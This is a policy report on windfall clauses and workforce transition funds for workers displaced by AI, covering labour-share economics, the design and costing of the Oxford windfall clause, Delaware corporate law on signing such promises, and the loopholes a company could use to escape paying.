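# Windfall clauses and workforce transition funds for workers displaced by AI

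## The problem: lost work and concentrated profits

A windfall clause is a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. A workforce transition fund is money set aside to help people who lose work to AI cover living costs, retraining or the search for a new job. Both respond to the worry that AI could take over much of the work people now do for pay, while most of the money it generates goes to the owners of a few companies. Some supporters add that sharing the money would make the arrival of very capable AI safer as well as fairer.

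Displacement here means the loss of work, hours, pay or job openings because AI does tasks that employers used to pay people to do. A translator who keeps all her clients but earns half her old rate for correcting machine output counts as displaced. So does a graduate who never gets a first job because the firms in her field have stopped hiring juniors. A scheme that paid only after a dismissal would not cover either of them.

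The windfall clause comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. A company (the signatory) signs a contract with a body that would receive and spend the money (the distributor). It signs before any windfall exists, when the promise costs it little in expectation. The company owes large payments only if its annual profits reach a level that no company has ever reached. As a rough marker, the report uses 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of gross world product. The clause is voluntary and needs no new law, and if the windfall never arrives, the company pays little or nothing.

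A workforce transition fund is a more ordinary kind of policy. It would probably include the measures that the Economic Policy Framework from Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, lists as support for hard-hit sectors: extended income support, subsidised retraining, job search allowances and help with relocation. The money could come from general taxation, a levy on AI companies, shares that the public owns, or a windfall clause. The two instruments can therefore be combined, with the clause used mainly to raise money and the fund mainly to spend it.

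### How one technology could do both

If an AI system can do the work of an insurer's 200 claims handlers at a tenth of the cost, the insurer stops paying their wages and pays the AI supplier instead. The money that went to wages is then split among the supplier's owners, the insurer's owners and, if premiums fall, customers. How much each group gets depends on competition. If dozens of suppliers sell similar systems, the price of AI falls towards the cost of running it and customers do well, but a supplier with no serious rival can charge just under the old wage bill. Enormous profits therefore require weak competition as well as a capable system, which is enough on its own to cause the job losses.

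There are reasons to expect weak competition. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) pointed to economies of scale, which favour giant firms because more data and computing power yield much better systems. AI also speeds up the development of the next generation of AI, so a company's lead can grow. O'Keefe and colleagues add that machine learning systems can apply what they learn in one field to neighbouring ones, which favours companies that work in many fields. If skills transfer badly between fields, however, they say the result might be a separate monopoly in each industry, none large enough to earn a windfall in their sense. Barr also described the opposite extreme, in which AI becomes a cheap commodity and start-ups have the same tools as everyone else.

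Profits go to owners, and ownership is very unequal. According to Barr's speech, the bottom half of US households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth, while the top tenth hold 59%. When income shifts from wages to profits, most of it therefore goes to people who are already wealthy.

Market power can also hurt the workers whom AI helps. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models two groups, workers whom AI replaces and workers whose labour it makes more valuable, and compares policies that leave the first group with the same wage. The workers whose labour becomes more valuable do best when competition is restored, less well when the government taxes part of the monopolist's profit, and worst when the government leaves the monopoly alone. In this model, restoring competition helps these workers more than taxing the profits does, but it also removes the windfall.

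The usual measure of the split between workers and owners is the labour share, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) as the percentage of output that goes to workers as compensation. For American businesses outside farming, it was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Hourly pay in those businesses, after inflation, fell 0.1% over the year to that quarter, while profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 17.8%.

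AI is mostly not to blame for the fall in workers' share of national income. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts the peak at 66.2% in late 1960. Barr dated the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes, in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), two decades before chatbots reached the workplace. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, cites Gregory Daco, the chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who thinks even the recent gains in productivity predate AI. The record low shows that pay can lag behind output for a long time without AI. If AI now lowers workers' share further, it will do so from an already low level.

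### When AI replaces workers and when it helps them

Whether AI pushes in that direction depends largely on how easily employers can replace people with it. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which employers increase the AI they use per hour of human work when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages.

Suppose a firm spends $50 on wages and $50 on AI, and the price of AI then halves while hourly wages stay put.

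| Elasticity | AI used per hour of human work | AI spending for every $50 of wages | Workers' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | $35 | 59% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | $50 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times as much | $100 | 33% |

In the top row, AI complements workers and is not much use without them. The firm buys somewhat more AI and each worker gets more done, which gives employers reason to compete for workers, so wages can rise. In the bottom row, AI substitutes for workers. The firm buys so much more of it that total spending on AI rises even though the price has halved, and the workers' share drops from a half to a third.

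There is evidence that AI complements workers in particular tasks. Barr cites an experiment in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first alone and then with AI. With AI, they took 40% less time on average and the quality rose by 18%. Those who had done worst unaided improved the most. These productivity gains are encouraging, but the experiment could not show whether an employer would keep as many workers once they could write reports faster.

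Pay can rise even when labour's share of income falls. If output per worker doubles from $100 to $200 while the labour share drops from 60% to 40%, pay rises from $60 to $80. If the share drops to 25%, pay falls to $50. O'Keefe and colleagues give the standard rule in a footnote: wages rise when the elasticity is below 1, and labour's share falls when it is above 1. The rule does not specify what happens to wages when the elasticity is above 1. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, models this for an economy that also uses ordinary physical capital. In that model, the labour share starts to fall once the elasticity passes 1, but wages fall only once it passes about 3. Between those values, AI takes over tasks but also expands production enough to sustain demand for workers, so wages rise while a growing share of income goes to owners.

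Yango considers an elasticity above that threshold empirically implausible. This seems fair for past automation but is weaker as a forecast, because estimates of the elasticity can only come from past technologies, which could do only part of what people do. The windfall clause is meant for a world in which machines can do nearly all of it.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, shows what changes in such a world with two short formulas. In the industrial age, output was

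Y = A F(K, L)

where A is technology, K is capital such as factories and equipment, and L is human labour. Companies could keep building more K, but nobody could quickly produce more people. Labour was the bottleneck, and as output in the advanced countries grew about 20-fold, wages grew in parallel. Now suppose that AI can do any cognitive work a person can do (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and that robots soon do the physical work as well. Output becomes

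Y = A F(K, L + M)

where M is machines. The argument is in the plus sign. One more machine does exactly what one more worker does, so no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs, and companies can go on building machines. Labour stops being scarce.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result with a different argument. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of national income tends to zero, even if humans still do some inessential work. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review a wider set of models. Full automation of production lowers the labour share in nearly all of them, but wages may rise or fall, depending partly on how much natural resources limit growth.

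These models assume full automation and don't estimate how likely it is. Their predictions about how income is split between labor and capital agree far more closely than their predictions about wages. Theory therefore gives stronger support to concerns about who owns the profits than to the prediction that most people will end up poorer.

### A temporary shock or a lasting fall

Job loss from new technology has usually been temporary for the economy as a whole, though often not for the people who lost their jobs. In a temporary shock, displaced workers search for jobs, perhaps retrain or move, and employers find other work for them. A lasting restructuring differs because the demand for human labour drops and stays down.

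Korinek and Suh simulated both kinds of outcome in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their baseline AGI scenario, machines take over every task within 20 years, and wages rise slowly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. When the same process takes five years, wages collapse after about three. A further scenario begins with an equally rapid burst of automation and an equally sharp fall in wages, but a long tail of tasks proves harder to automate, investment catches up, and wages start to grow again. In year three, a government would have trouble telling this path from the five-year one.

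This is awkward because the two cases call for different policies. For a temporary shock, Anthropic recommends temporary support that ends as the labour market recovers. This kind of support includes longer unemployment benefits, retraining, help with moving costs, and wage insurance, which temporarily covers part of the pay gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. All of these measures are designed for workers who have a job to go to. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility that there won't be one, because technology might move so fast that workers' new skills are out of date by the time they finish learning them.

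If demand for labour stays low, people need an income that doesn't depend on finding work, and governments need a new source of money to fund it. Tax systems take a larger share of wages than of profits, as Anthropic points out, so a shift from wages to profits reduces tax revenue as a share of the economy just as spending on income support rises. Benefits based on a person's old salary also become harder to defend when the job disappeared years ago. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a short shock could do harm in a long one, because they tie income more tightly to employment. A government could also make the opposite mistake by launching a permanent income programme during a two-year slump, which would be expensive and hard to withdraw.

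Nobody knows yet which case applies. In July 2026 Barr saw little evidence of displacement across the economy, but some signs that young people were finding it harder to get into certain jobs. Forecasts for the next few years vary widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models three paths to 2030, called modest, substantial and extreme. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and raises unemployment by about a tenth of a point, which would barely affect a normal benefit system.

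### Who pays, when, to whom, and with what effect

Any policy of this kind has to settle these four things, and the answers pull against each other.

In the insurance example, much of the saving may stay with the insurer, even though the AI company is the obvious candidate to pay. The insurer would never sign a windfall clause, which binds only the companies that choose to sign it, but a tax can reach both companies.

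Timing is a particular weakness of the windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that unemployment could rise without any company earning a windfall, and the clause would then do nothing. Fifty moderately profitable AI companies could displace as many people as one very profitable one. A transition fund can pay out much earlier if it already has money and a rule for when payments begin.

Choosing recipients is hard even within one country, because a graduate who was never hired has no dismissal letter to prove the loss. It is harder across borders. Poor countries have often grown by offering cheap labour to manufacturers, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that AI may close off that route. Many of the people who lose most could live in countries with no large AI company to tax, while taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them.

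Money can replace lost income fairly reliably if it arrives. It is much less certain that money can get people back into work, and Anthropic says that financial support is necessary but not sufficient.

### Distributional safety

This report uses "distributional safety" for the idea that how AI's gains and losses are shared affects whether the transition to advanced AI stays stable and well governed. The term covers a family of arguments and has no established source in this economic sense. It is easy to confuse with "distributional AGI safety", which Tomašev and colleagues use in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) for the safety of many interacting AI agents. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies "distributional safety" itself to multi-agent systems.

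One argument for sharing AI profits widely is that people with a financial cushion are less likely to turn to unrest or demand drastic measures. Another is that wide sharing keeps a few shareholders from gaining lasting political power. A third is that companies may have less reason to cut corners in the race to develop AI if the winner must give away much of the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues make versions of the first two arguments, and Korinek lists social and political stability as a policy challenge separate from inequality.

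All three are claims about cause and effect, and they could be false even if sharing the gains is right. Someone who thinks extreme inequality is unjust has a reason to support a windfall clause even in a calm society, but someone who cares only about preventing an AI catastrophe has a reason only if at least one of these mechanisms works.

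## How a windfall clause works

### From a principle to a contract

The phrase "windfall clause" comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines smarter than people in nearly every field. Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which developers would build such machines only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Companies could follow the principle and still make money. For instance, a company might promise that its shareholders would receive all profits up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and everyone on Earth would share the rest. Bostrom expected the promise to cost almost nothing, because hardly any company has a realistic chance of reaching such a ceiling.

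Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford liked the idea but didn't pursue it for some years because they weren't sure that directors could lawfully promise away their shareholders' money. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe describes researching the question as an intern in the summer of 2018, concluding that directors could lawfully sign, and then leading the full report, which O'Keefe and colleagues published in January 2020.

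O'Keefe and colleagues propose a much gentler clause than Bostrom's, in which companies give away a rising share of their profits as those profits grow. Under Bostrom's version, a company would give away all profit above a ceiling, so one with $5 trillion in profits would give away $4 trillion and have no reason to earn more. O'Keefe and colleagues also tie the thresholds to the size of the world economy, so that a profit that looks enormous today wouldn't trigger large payments in a future where everyone is far richer.

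### How much a company would owe

The windfall function, the formula that sets the payment, works like income tax brackets. Each year the company owes nothing on pre-tax profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above 10%.

A company with profits of 2% of gross world product therefore owes

(0 × 0.1%) + (0.01 × 0.9%) + (0.20 × 1%) = 0.209% of gross world product

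which is about a tenth of its profits. The table applies the same brackets to a world economy of $120 trillion a year, a round number close to its present size.

| Annual profit | Share of gross world product | Payment | Payment as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.08% | nothing | 0% |
| $200 billion | 0.17% | $0.8 billion | 0.4% |
| $400 billion | 0.33% | $2.8 billion | 0.7% |
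| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion | 10% |
| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.17 trillion | 18% |

In 2018, Apple earned $59.5 billion and would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company above the first bracket, the Saudi state oil company Saudi Aramco, which earned about $111 billion in a world economy of $85.8 trillion. It would have owed 1% of the $25 billion above the first bracket, or roughly $250 million. A technology company that earned $200 billion today would owe $800 million. If its products had displaced a million workers, that would come to $800 each. Nearly all the money in this design comes from profits above 1% of gross world product, which is now about twenty times what Apple earned in 2018.

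The brackets are only an illustration, which O'Keefe and colleagues judge against six requirements:

- Transparency: outsiders can easily check what a company owes.
- Scale-sensitivity: the amount depends on the size of the world economy at the time.
- Adequacy: the payments are large enough to matter for the problems that motivate the clause.
- Pre-windfall commitment: the company starts paying small amounts before its profits reach windfall levels.
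- Incentive alignment: the company always keeps more money by earning more.
- Competitiveness: a signatory can still hold its own against companies that haven't signed.

The brackets align incentives well. A company that passes the 1% threshold by a dollar owes 20 cents on that dollar and nothing extra on the rest, so it gains nothing by keeping its profits below the threshold. Even in the top bracket, it keeps half of each additional dollar before tax. The 1% rate in the second bracket serves as the pre-windfall commitment. It is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity, and it would let the company and the distributor practise while the sums are small. It would also make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound. Transparency depends mostly on naming in advance whose estimate of gross world product counts, such as the World Bank's,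 and requiring the company to report its subsidiaries' profits together with its own.

Adequacy and scale-sensitivity are harder to satisfy together. In the main example in the 2020 report, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion according to a projection by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Both figures are in 2010 dollars. The company owes:

- nothing on the first $268 billion;
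- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion;
- 20% of the last $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion a year, more than Americans gave to charity in 2018. If the distributor divided it equally among eight billion people, each would get about $61.

According to a footnote, gross world product could be higher if the projection leaves out the effects of advanced AI. If AI doubled world output to $536 trillion, for example, the same $5 trillion would be slightly less than 1% of gross world product, and the payment would drop from $488 billion to about $45 billion. That seems fair if most people have shared in the growth. But if the growth has gone mainly to the owners of several AI companies, each earning just under 1% of gross world product, the clause would raise very little in the situation it was meant for.

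### What the promise costs on the day of signing

A company deciding whether to sign would want to know what the possible bill is worth today, given how unlikely and distant it is. O'Keefe and colleagues work this out for a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion by 2060. If it succeeds, they assume it will owe $488.12 billion every year forever. They discount future payments at 10% a year, roughly the return that investors in internet software companies expect. With t as the number of years since 2019, their calculation is

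0.01 × Σ ($488.12 billion × 0.9^t), from t = 41 onwards = $649 million

There is a small mistake in the discounting. A dollar invested at 10% grows to $1.10 in a year, so a dollar due in a year is worth 1/1.1, or about 91 cents, today. Multiplying by 0.9 makes it worth 90 cents. The difference compounds over four decades, and the standard method gives

0.01 × Σ ($488.12 billion ÷ 1.1^t), from t = 41 onwards = $1.08 billion

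which is about two-thirds more.

O'Keefe and colleagues compare their figure with the $414 million (also in 2010 dollars) that the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year. They conclude that the clause would cost only about 60% more than leading corporate philanthropy. With the corrected discounting, it would cost $1.08 billion, or 2.6 times what Gilead gave. However, Gilead's figure covers one year of giving, while the clause's figure covers the whole promise for all time. Spread over equal yearly instalments at the same 10% rate, $1.08 billion comes to roughly $100 million a year, about a quarter of Gilead's donations. So even after the correction, the promise looks cheap for a company in 2019.

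The clause's expected cost is much higher if the windfall is closer. The 2060 date is based on a survey in which AI researchers' median guess for when AI would outperform people at all economically relevant tasks was 2061. If payments of the same size began ten years after signing, the expected cost would be about $21 billion. If the company's chance of success were also 10% instead of 1%, the cost would be about $207 billion, too much for a board to treat as ordinary charity. O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive for this reason, because a company with a clear prospect of a windfall has much more to lose by signing.

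Proponents suggest that a company that signs a windfall clause would gain goodwill from customers, an advantage in recruiting researchers who value such commitments, and some protection against governments that might otherwise seize its profits or tax them heavily. There is a precedent for seeking that protection. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made so much money from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

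O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a windfall clause can cost a company almost nothing and still be worth much to the public. Shareholders discount distant costs steeply, they say, but the public shouldn't apply the same discount to something like a lasting concentration of power. They add that people might worry less about AI as soon as companies sign, long before those companies pay anything. Both points are reasonable, but neither helps much with paying for a workforce transition fund. A fund needs cash when people lose their jobs, and the clause is cheap for companies because the cash will probably never come, or will come decades later.

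### Other ways to write the formula

The simplest change is to move the thresholds or the rates, or to replace the brackets with a smooth curve. Another option is to ask less of companies more likely to earn a windfall, since the same promise costs them more in expectation. That might persuade the leading developers to sign, but the companies with the best chance of a windfall would then promise the smallest share of it.

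A bigger change would be to base payments on the company's market value, meaning the total price of its shares. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that this might be the better trigger, because a company can hold its profits down by spending more but has little reason to push down its own share price. This trigger would also apply to a company that investors value very highly years before it makes much profit. However, the company could then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

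Paying in shares avoids that problem. Suppose a company has 100 shares and promises to create 25 more for the distributor if its profits or market value pass a set level. The distributor then owns a fifth of the company and receives a fifth of all later dividends. The company hands over no cash, and the existing shareholders bear the cost because each of their shares now earns a smaller part of the profits. The company could set this up in advance with contingent convertible bonds, which are loans that turn into shares when a stated event happens. The distributor would hold the bonds from the start but could convert them only after a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues would give the distributor non-voting shares, partly to avoid legal trouble over who controls the company, so the distributor would receive income from AI but have no say over it.

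A recent pledge by Anthropic resembles the share-based version but doesn't wait for a windfall. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the company said in October 2026 it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. Investors had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, and at that valuation the stake would be worth nearly $50 billion. Under the illustrative brackets, a company in today's world economy would owe that much in one year only if its profits reached about $1.4 trillion.

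Anthropic's fund would be part of the company, whereas a windfall clause pays a separate distributor. Anthropic has said little about who would benefit, beyond mentioning nonprofits and possibly payments to "specific populations". Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the plan was still too abstract to judge.

The last variant caps what each investor can earn and sends the rest to the distributor, as OpenAI arranged in 2019. A cap more directly limits how rich a few lucky shareholders can become, but once they reach the cap, they remain shareholders who can never receive another dividend.

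### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues want a distributor that spends the money effectively, is accountable for its decisions, gives ordinary people a voice and is acceptable to the companies. They sketch three designs in an appendix.

Experts in fields such as public health and economics would manage the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, making grants wherever the evidence suggests a dollar will do the most good. Most of the fund's design is meant to prevent corruption. Several managers would have to approve each grant, no manager could approve a grant that mainly benefits their own country, and an outside party would have a contractual right to sue managers who strayed from the fund's purpose.

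The Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. O'Keefe suggested to the Future of Life Institute that about 80,000 trusts, each for 100,000 people, might be more manageable than a single trust for everyone. Beneficiaries could hold the trustees to account in court. The trust might also buy the company or some of its assets, so part of the money would go back to investors.

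The AI for Good Fund would pay specialist teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. One team might work on health, for example, and another on infrastructure. An oversight body would create, merge and close the teams. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives might share seats on its board.

Displaced workers have no special claim under the first two designs. The third could include a team for unemployment caused by automation, which might pay people for useful things no employer pays for, such as studying or helping in their communities. The expert panel would probably give displaced workers in rich countries very little. O'Keefe and colleagues cite an estimate that an extra year of healthy life can cost as little as $100 in a poor country, while American health officials consider $50,000 good value. A panel that relied on those figures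 would fund malaria prevention before retraining for an insurance clerk. Anyone who wants a windfall clause to finance a workforce transition fund would have to write that purpose into the contract.

### Why not just tax it?

Governments already tax profits, and elected governments have a better claim than a private panel to decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this, and they acknowledge that companies might comply with a tax more reliably than with a contract. They don't propose the clause as a substitute for taxation, and a private contract couldn't stop a government from taxing the windfall.

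Proponents want a windfall clause as well as taxes mainly because tax revenue mostly stays in the country that collects it. Foreign aid made up 1.2% of the US federal budget in 2016. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, O'Keefe made the moral argument that people who didn't know whether they would be born in an industrial country or a poorer one would probably choose to spread the gains more equally than the world does now. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe also said that charities tend to get more out of each dollar than governments do. That depends heavily on the charity. Where a government could do better, the distributor could pass the money on to it.

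Supporters think a windfall clause is easier to secure than a worldwide tax because they need to persuade only a handful of companies, not many governments. They also have reason to secure the promise early, since a company that has already earned a windfall could spend enormous sums lobbying against a new tax. The clause's main weakness is that nobody can force a company to sign it.

A company that paid the full current US federal tax rate of 21% on $5 trillion in profit would pay $1.05 trillion, more than twice what it would pay under the clause. With the illustrative brackets, the clause would raise more than the tax only if profits exceeded about 11% of gross world product, which O'Keefe and colleagues find hard to imagine. So for any windfall they consider likely, an ordinary tax could raise more, and the case for the clause depends on where the money goes.

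A company could end up owing both a payment under the clause and a windfall tax. In a shorter conference version of their report, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest releasing the company from the clause if the combined burden exceeds some reasonable limit. In the full report, they instead argue that a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax should replace the clause, but a poorly designed national one should not. Because a contract can't specify decades ahead which taxes qualify, they propose letting a company petition an independent international body to decide whether a particular tax does.

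## Would a company keep the promise?

A windfall clause is easy to keep while it costs nothing. Keeping it would be harder years later, when the company has different directors, owes hundreds of billions of dollars a year and can hire any lawyer it likes. Shareholders might argue that the original directors had no right to sign the clause. The company might also look for a way around the contract, or refuse to pay and leave enforcement to the courts.

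### Whether directors may sign

O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware law because more large American companies are incorporated in Delaware than in any other state. Directors there must act in the corporation's best interests, but that duty may still allow them to give away a tenth of its profits. Under the business judgment rule, courts largely defer to directors' decisions, even when the benefit is uncertain or hard to express in money. Without the rule, directors would avoid any risk that might look foolish afterwards, including risks that pay off on average.

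Gifts must also be reasonable. Delaware courts take guidance from the federal tax code, which lets a company deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income. In the only Delaware case on the point, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, shareholders disputed a gift to a museum. One side put it at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court approved the gift without deciding which figure was right. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court struck down a corporate donation.

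A payment under the clause could far exceed that guideline. In a world economy of $120 trillion, a company with $12 trillion in profits would owe 18% of them. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the promise to stock options. In 2005, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Earlier that year, investors had valued the company at only $100 million. The grant looks excessive in hindsight, but it was probably appropriate at the time because nobody knew how successful Facebook would become.

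The analogy with stock options holds for timing but is weaker for purpose. Options give a chief executive a reason to make the company more valuable, while a windfall clause brings the company goodwill and political protection, which may be worth a great deal but are harder for a director to value. O'Keefe and colleagues also admit that judges are more likely than usual to depart from precedent when a contract is this novel.

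Deadlines for shareholder lawsuits would help a company that pays out under a windfall clause. A shareholder who thinks the directors broke their duty by agreeing to the clause generally has three years from its signing to sue. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a shareholder objected in 1990 to a ten-year shipping contract from 1986 that allegedly favoured insiders, and argued that each payment was a new wrong. The court disagreed because the contract already obliged the company to pay. By that logic, the deadline for challenging a windfall clause could pass decades before the first large payment.

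Even if a late challenge succeeded, courts are very reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of a third party, in this case the distributor, as long as it is innocent. In the *Revlon* takeover case, a Delaware court blocked parts of a deal that a friendly bidder had already signed, and the judge seems to have thought the bidder had helped shut out a rival. A distributor run by the signatory's own executives might get less sympathy than an independent one.

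O'Keefe and colleagues also see a promising starting point in China's Company Law, which requires companies to "bear social responsibilities", although the provision is unenforceable. They stress that they are not experts in Chinese law.

### When the signatory is worth a trillion dollars

The legal argument depends on the promise being cheap when the company makes it. The 2020 calculation assumed a company with a 1% chance of a windfall four decades away. With the discounting corrected, the promise cost that company about $1.1 billion. Today's leading developers are in a different position. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

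That price doesn't prove that investors expect a windfall. At the 10% discount rate that O'Keefe and colleagues use, a company that earns $125 billion a year forever is worth $1.25 trillion, and $125 billion is barely enough to trigger any payment under their illustrative brackets. But part of the price may reflect a small chance of something far bigger, and the price itself limits how large that chance can be. Suppose a windfall means profits of $2.4 trillion a year, starting in ten years and continuing forever. If those profits were certain, they would be worth

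$2.4 trillion ÷ 0.10 ÷ 1.1^9 = $10.2 trillion

today. So even if the company were worthless without a windfall, a price of $1.25 trillion would imply no more than a 12% chance of one. The clause would take $251 billion of each year's $2.4 trillion, or about 10.5%. Its expected cost therefore can't exceed

0.105 × $1.25 trillion = $131 billion

If only a tenth of the company's price depends on the windfall, the expected cost drops to $13 billion, still twelve times the corrected figure for the company in 2019. Spread over equal instalments, the high estimate comes to $13 billion a year and the low one to $1.3 billion a year. A company with a taxable income of $20 billion could deduct donations of up to $2 billion a year. The low estimate would therefore fall within the courts' rough guideline, while the high one would far exceed it.

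The low-cost argument is thus much weaker for the companies that matter most, though it may still hold if a windfall looks unlikely. But the directors of those companies may need the argument less. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which have to consider their mission as well as their shareholders (OpenAI, 2025), whereas O'Keefe and colleagues mainly analysed ordinary corporations. The directors of a company whose stated mission is to benefit humanity should find a large gift easier to defend.

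Getting companies to want to sign a windfall clause is probably harder than getting them to keep it, since a company has more to lose by signing the closer it is to a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues infer that signing is, if anything, evidence that a company doesn't expect a windfall soon.

### Ways around the contract

The simplest way for a signatory to avoid paying is to move its AI business, and with it the profits, into a subsidiary, parent or sister company that never signed, much as multinationals shift profits to avoid tax. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the parent company sign and would count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. They also point out that moving profits to dodge the clause could be illegal, for example by breaching the duty to perform a contract in good faith.

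A company might pay the windfall out to shareholders as dividends before the distributor can collect. That would be illegal under a binding clause, because a company may pay dividends only from its surplus, and the surplus has to account for what it owes under the clause. A promise that isn't legally binding lacks this protection. The company could also spend the money on data centres and salaries so that it never counts as profit. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the accounting rules for later work, and say only that the clause shouldn't penalise prudent reinvestment.

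The third way to escape the clause is to sell the technology to a company that hasn't signed. Suppose the technology is worth $3 trillion and the clause will take two-thirds of that, leaving shareholders $1 trillion. The sale price counts as profit, so the clause takes two-thirds of that too. Shareholders lose out at any price below $3 trillion, and at $3 trillion or more the distributor gets at least as much as it would have without the sale. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that directors who sold for less would fail in their duty to shareholders.

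This works if everyone knows what the technology is worth and the clause takes the same share of a sale as of later profits. The illustrative brackets don't take the same share of both. Suppose a company sells a promising research unit for $100 billion before outsiders see its potential, and has no other profits that year. In a $120 trillion economy, payments start when a company's annual profits reach $120 billion, so the seller owes nothing. The buyer owes nothing either, even if the unit later earns $2.4 trillion a year.

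The seller's shareholders can even keep a stake in any windfall. John Bridge, who studied the clause as a law student, describes a major shareholder who privately thinks that one business unit has an 80% chance of triggering the clause. The shareholder pushes the company to sell that unit to a non-signatory for shares in the buyer, and the company then distributes those shares to its own shareholders as a dividend. The shareholders still own part of the technology, but the clause no longer applies to it.

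### A trillion-dollar search for loopholes

O'Keefe and colleagues expect there are other loopholes they haven't found. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued in 2020 that this is close to unavoidable because the two sides have such different budgets. A signatory that makes $11 trillion in a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to get out of the clause for that year alone. The people who draft the clause have to anticipate everything those lawyers might try, decades earlier and on a budget that suits a promise that will probably never matter. Even if they spent an extravagant $10 million, the company could spend a million times as much.

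Leike looked for legal battles in which one side outspent the other by a million to one and didn't find any. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's sued two activists over a leaflet and allegedly spent several million dollars. The activists, a part-time bar worker and an unemployed postal worker, mostly represented themselves and spent about £30,000 over ten years, so the ratio was less than a thousand to one. They lost, although the judge upheld some of their claims. When American states won $206 billion over 25 years from the tobacco industry, their legal fees exceeded $8 billion, so a million-to-one ratio would have required the tobacco companies to spend only $8,000 on their defense.

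Leike's $10 trillion figure fits a clause like Bostrom's, which takes all profits above $1 trillion, but it is too high for the clause that O'Keefe and colleagues propose. Under their brackets, a company with $11 trillion in profits in a $120 trillion economy would owe about $1.97 trillion, and it would have no reason to spend more than that. It could still outspend the drafters by almost 200,000 to one.

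Legal spending probably has diminishing returns at trial. Once a company has hired the best lawyers and searched all the evidence, another billion dollars probably won't buy much, and the result depends mostly on the facts and the judge. But the company could also spend its money outside the courtroom, perhaps lobbying for a law that cancels the contract or reorganising its business so that the dispute never reaches a judge.

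The ratio also leaves out the distributor's own legal spending. Once the windfall arrives, the distributor has a claim worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors might well pay its lawyers in return for a small share of the winnings. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the contract could require the signatory to pay the distributor's legal fees and share any AI that gives the signatory an advantage in court. Those measures could make the trial fairer, but they can't fix bad drafting in the original contract.

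### When breaking the contract is cheaper

A company might simply break the promise, but O'Keefe and colleagues make a good case that it would be legally binding in America. If the distributor promised something in return, such as publicising the gift, the clause would be an ordinary contract. American courts also tend to enforce promises to charities. California and New York still require that somebody acted on the promise, but setting up a distributor would count.

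The usefulness of a binding contract depends on what a court orders when someone breaks it, and Bridge thinks English courts would order too little. Other common law countries have broadly similar rules, though Bridge didn't test the argument against each country's rules.

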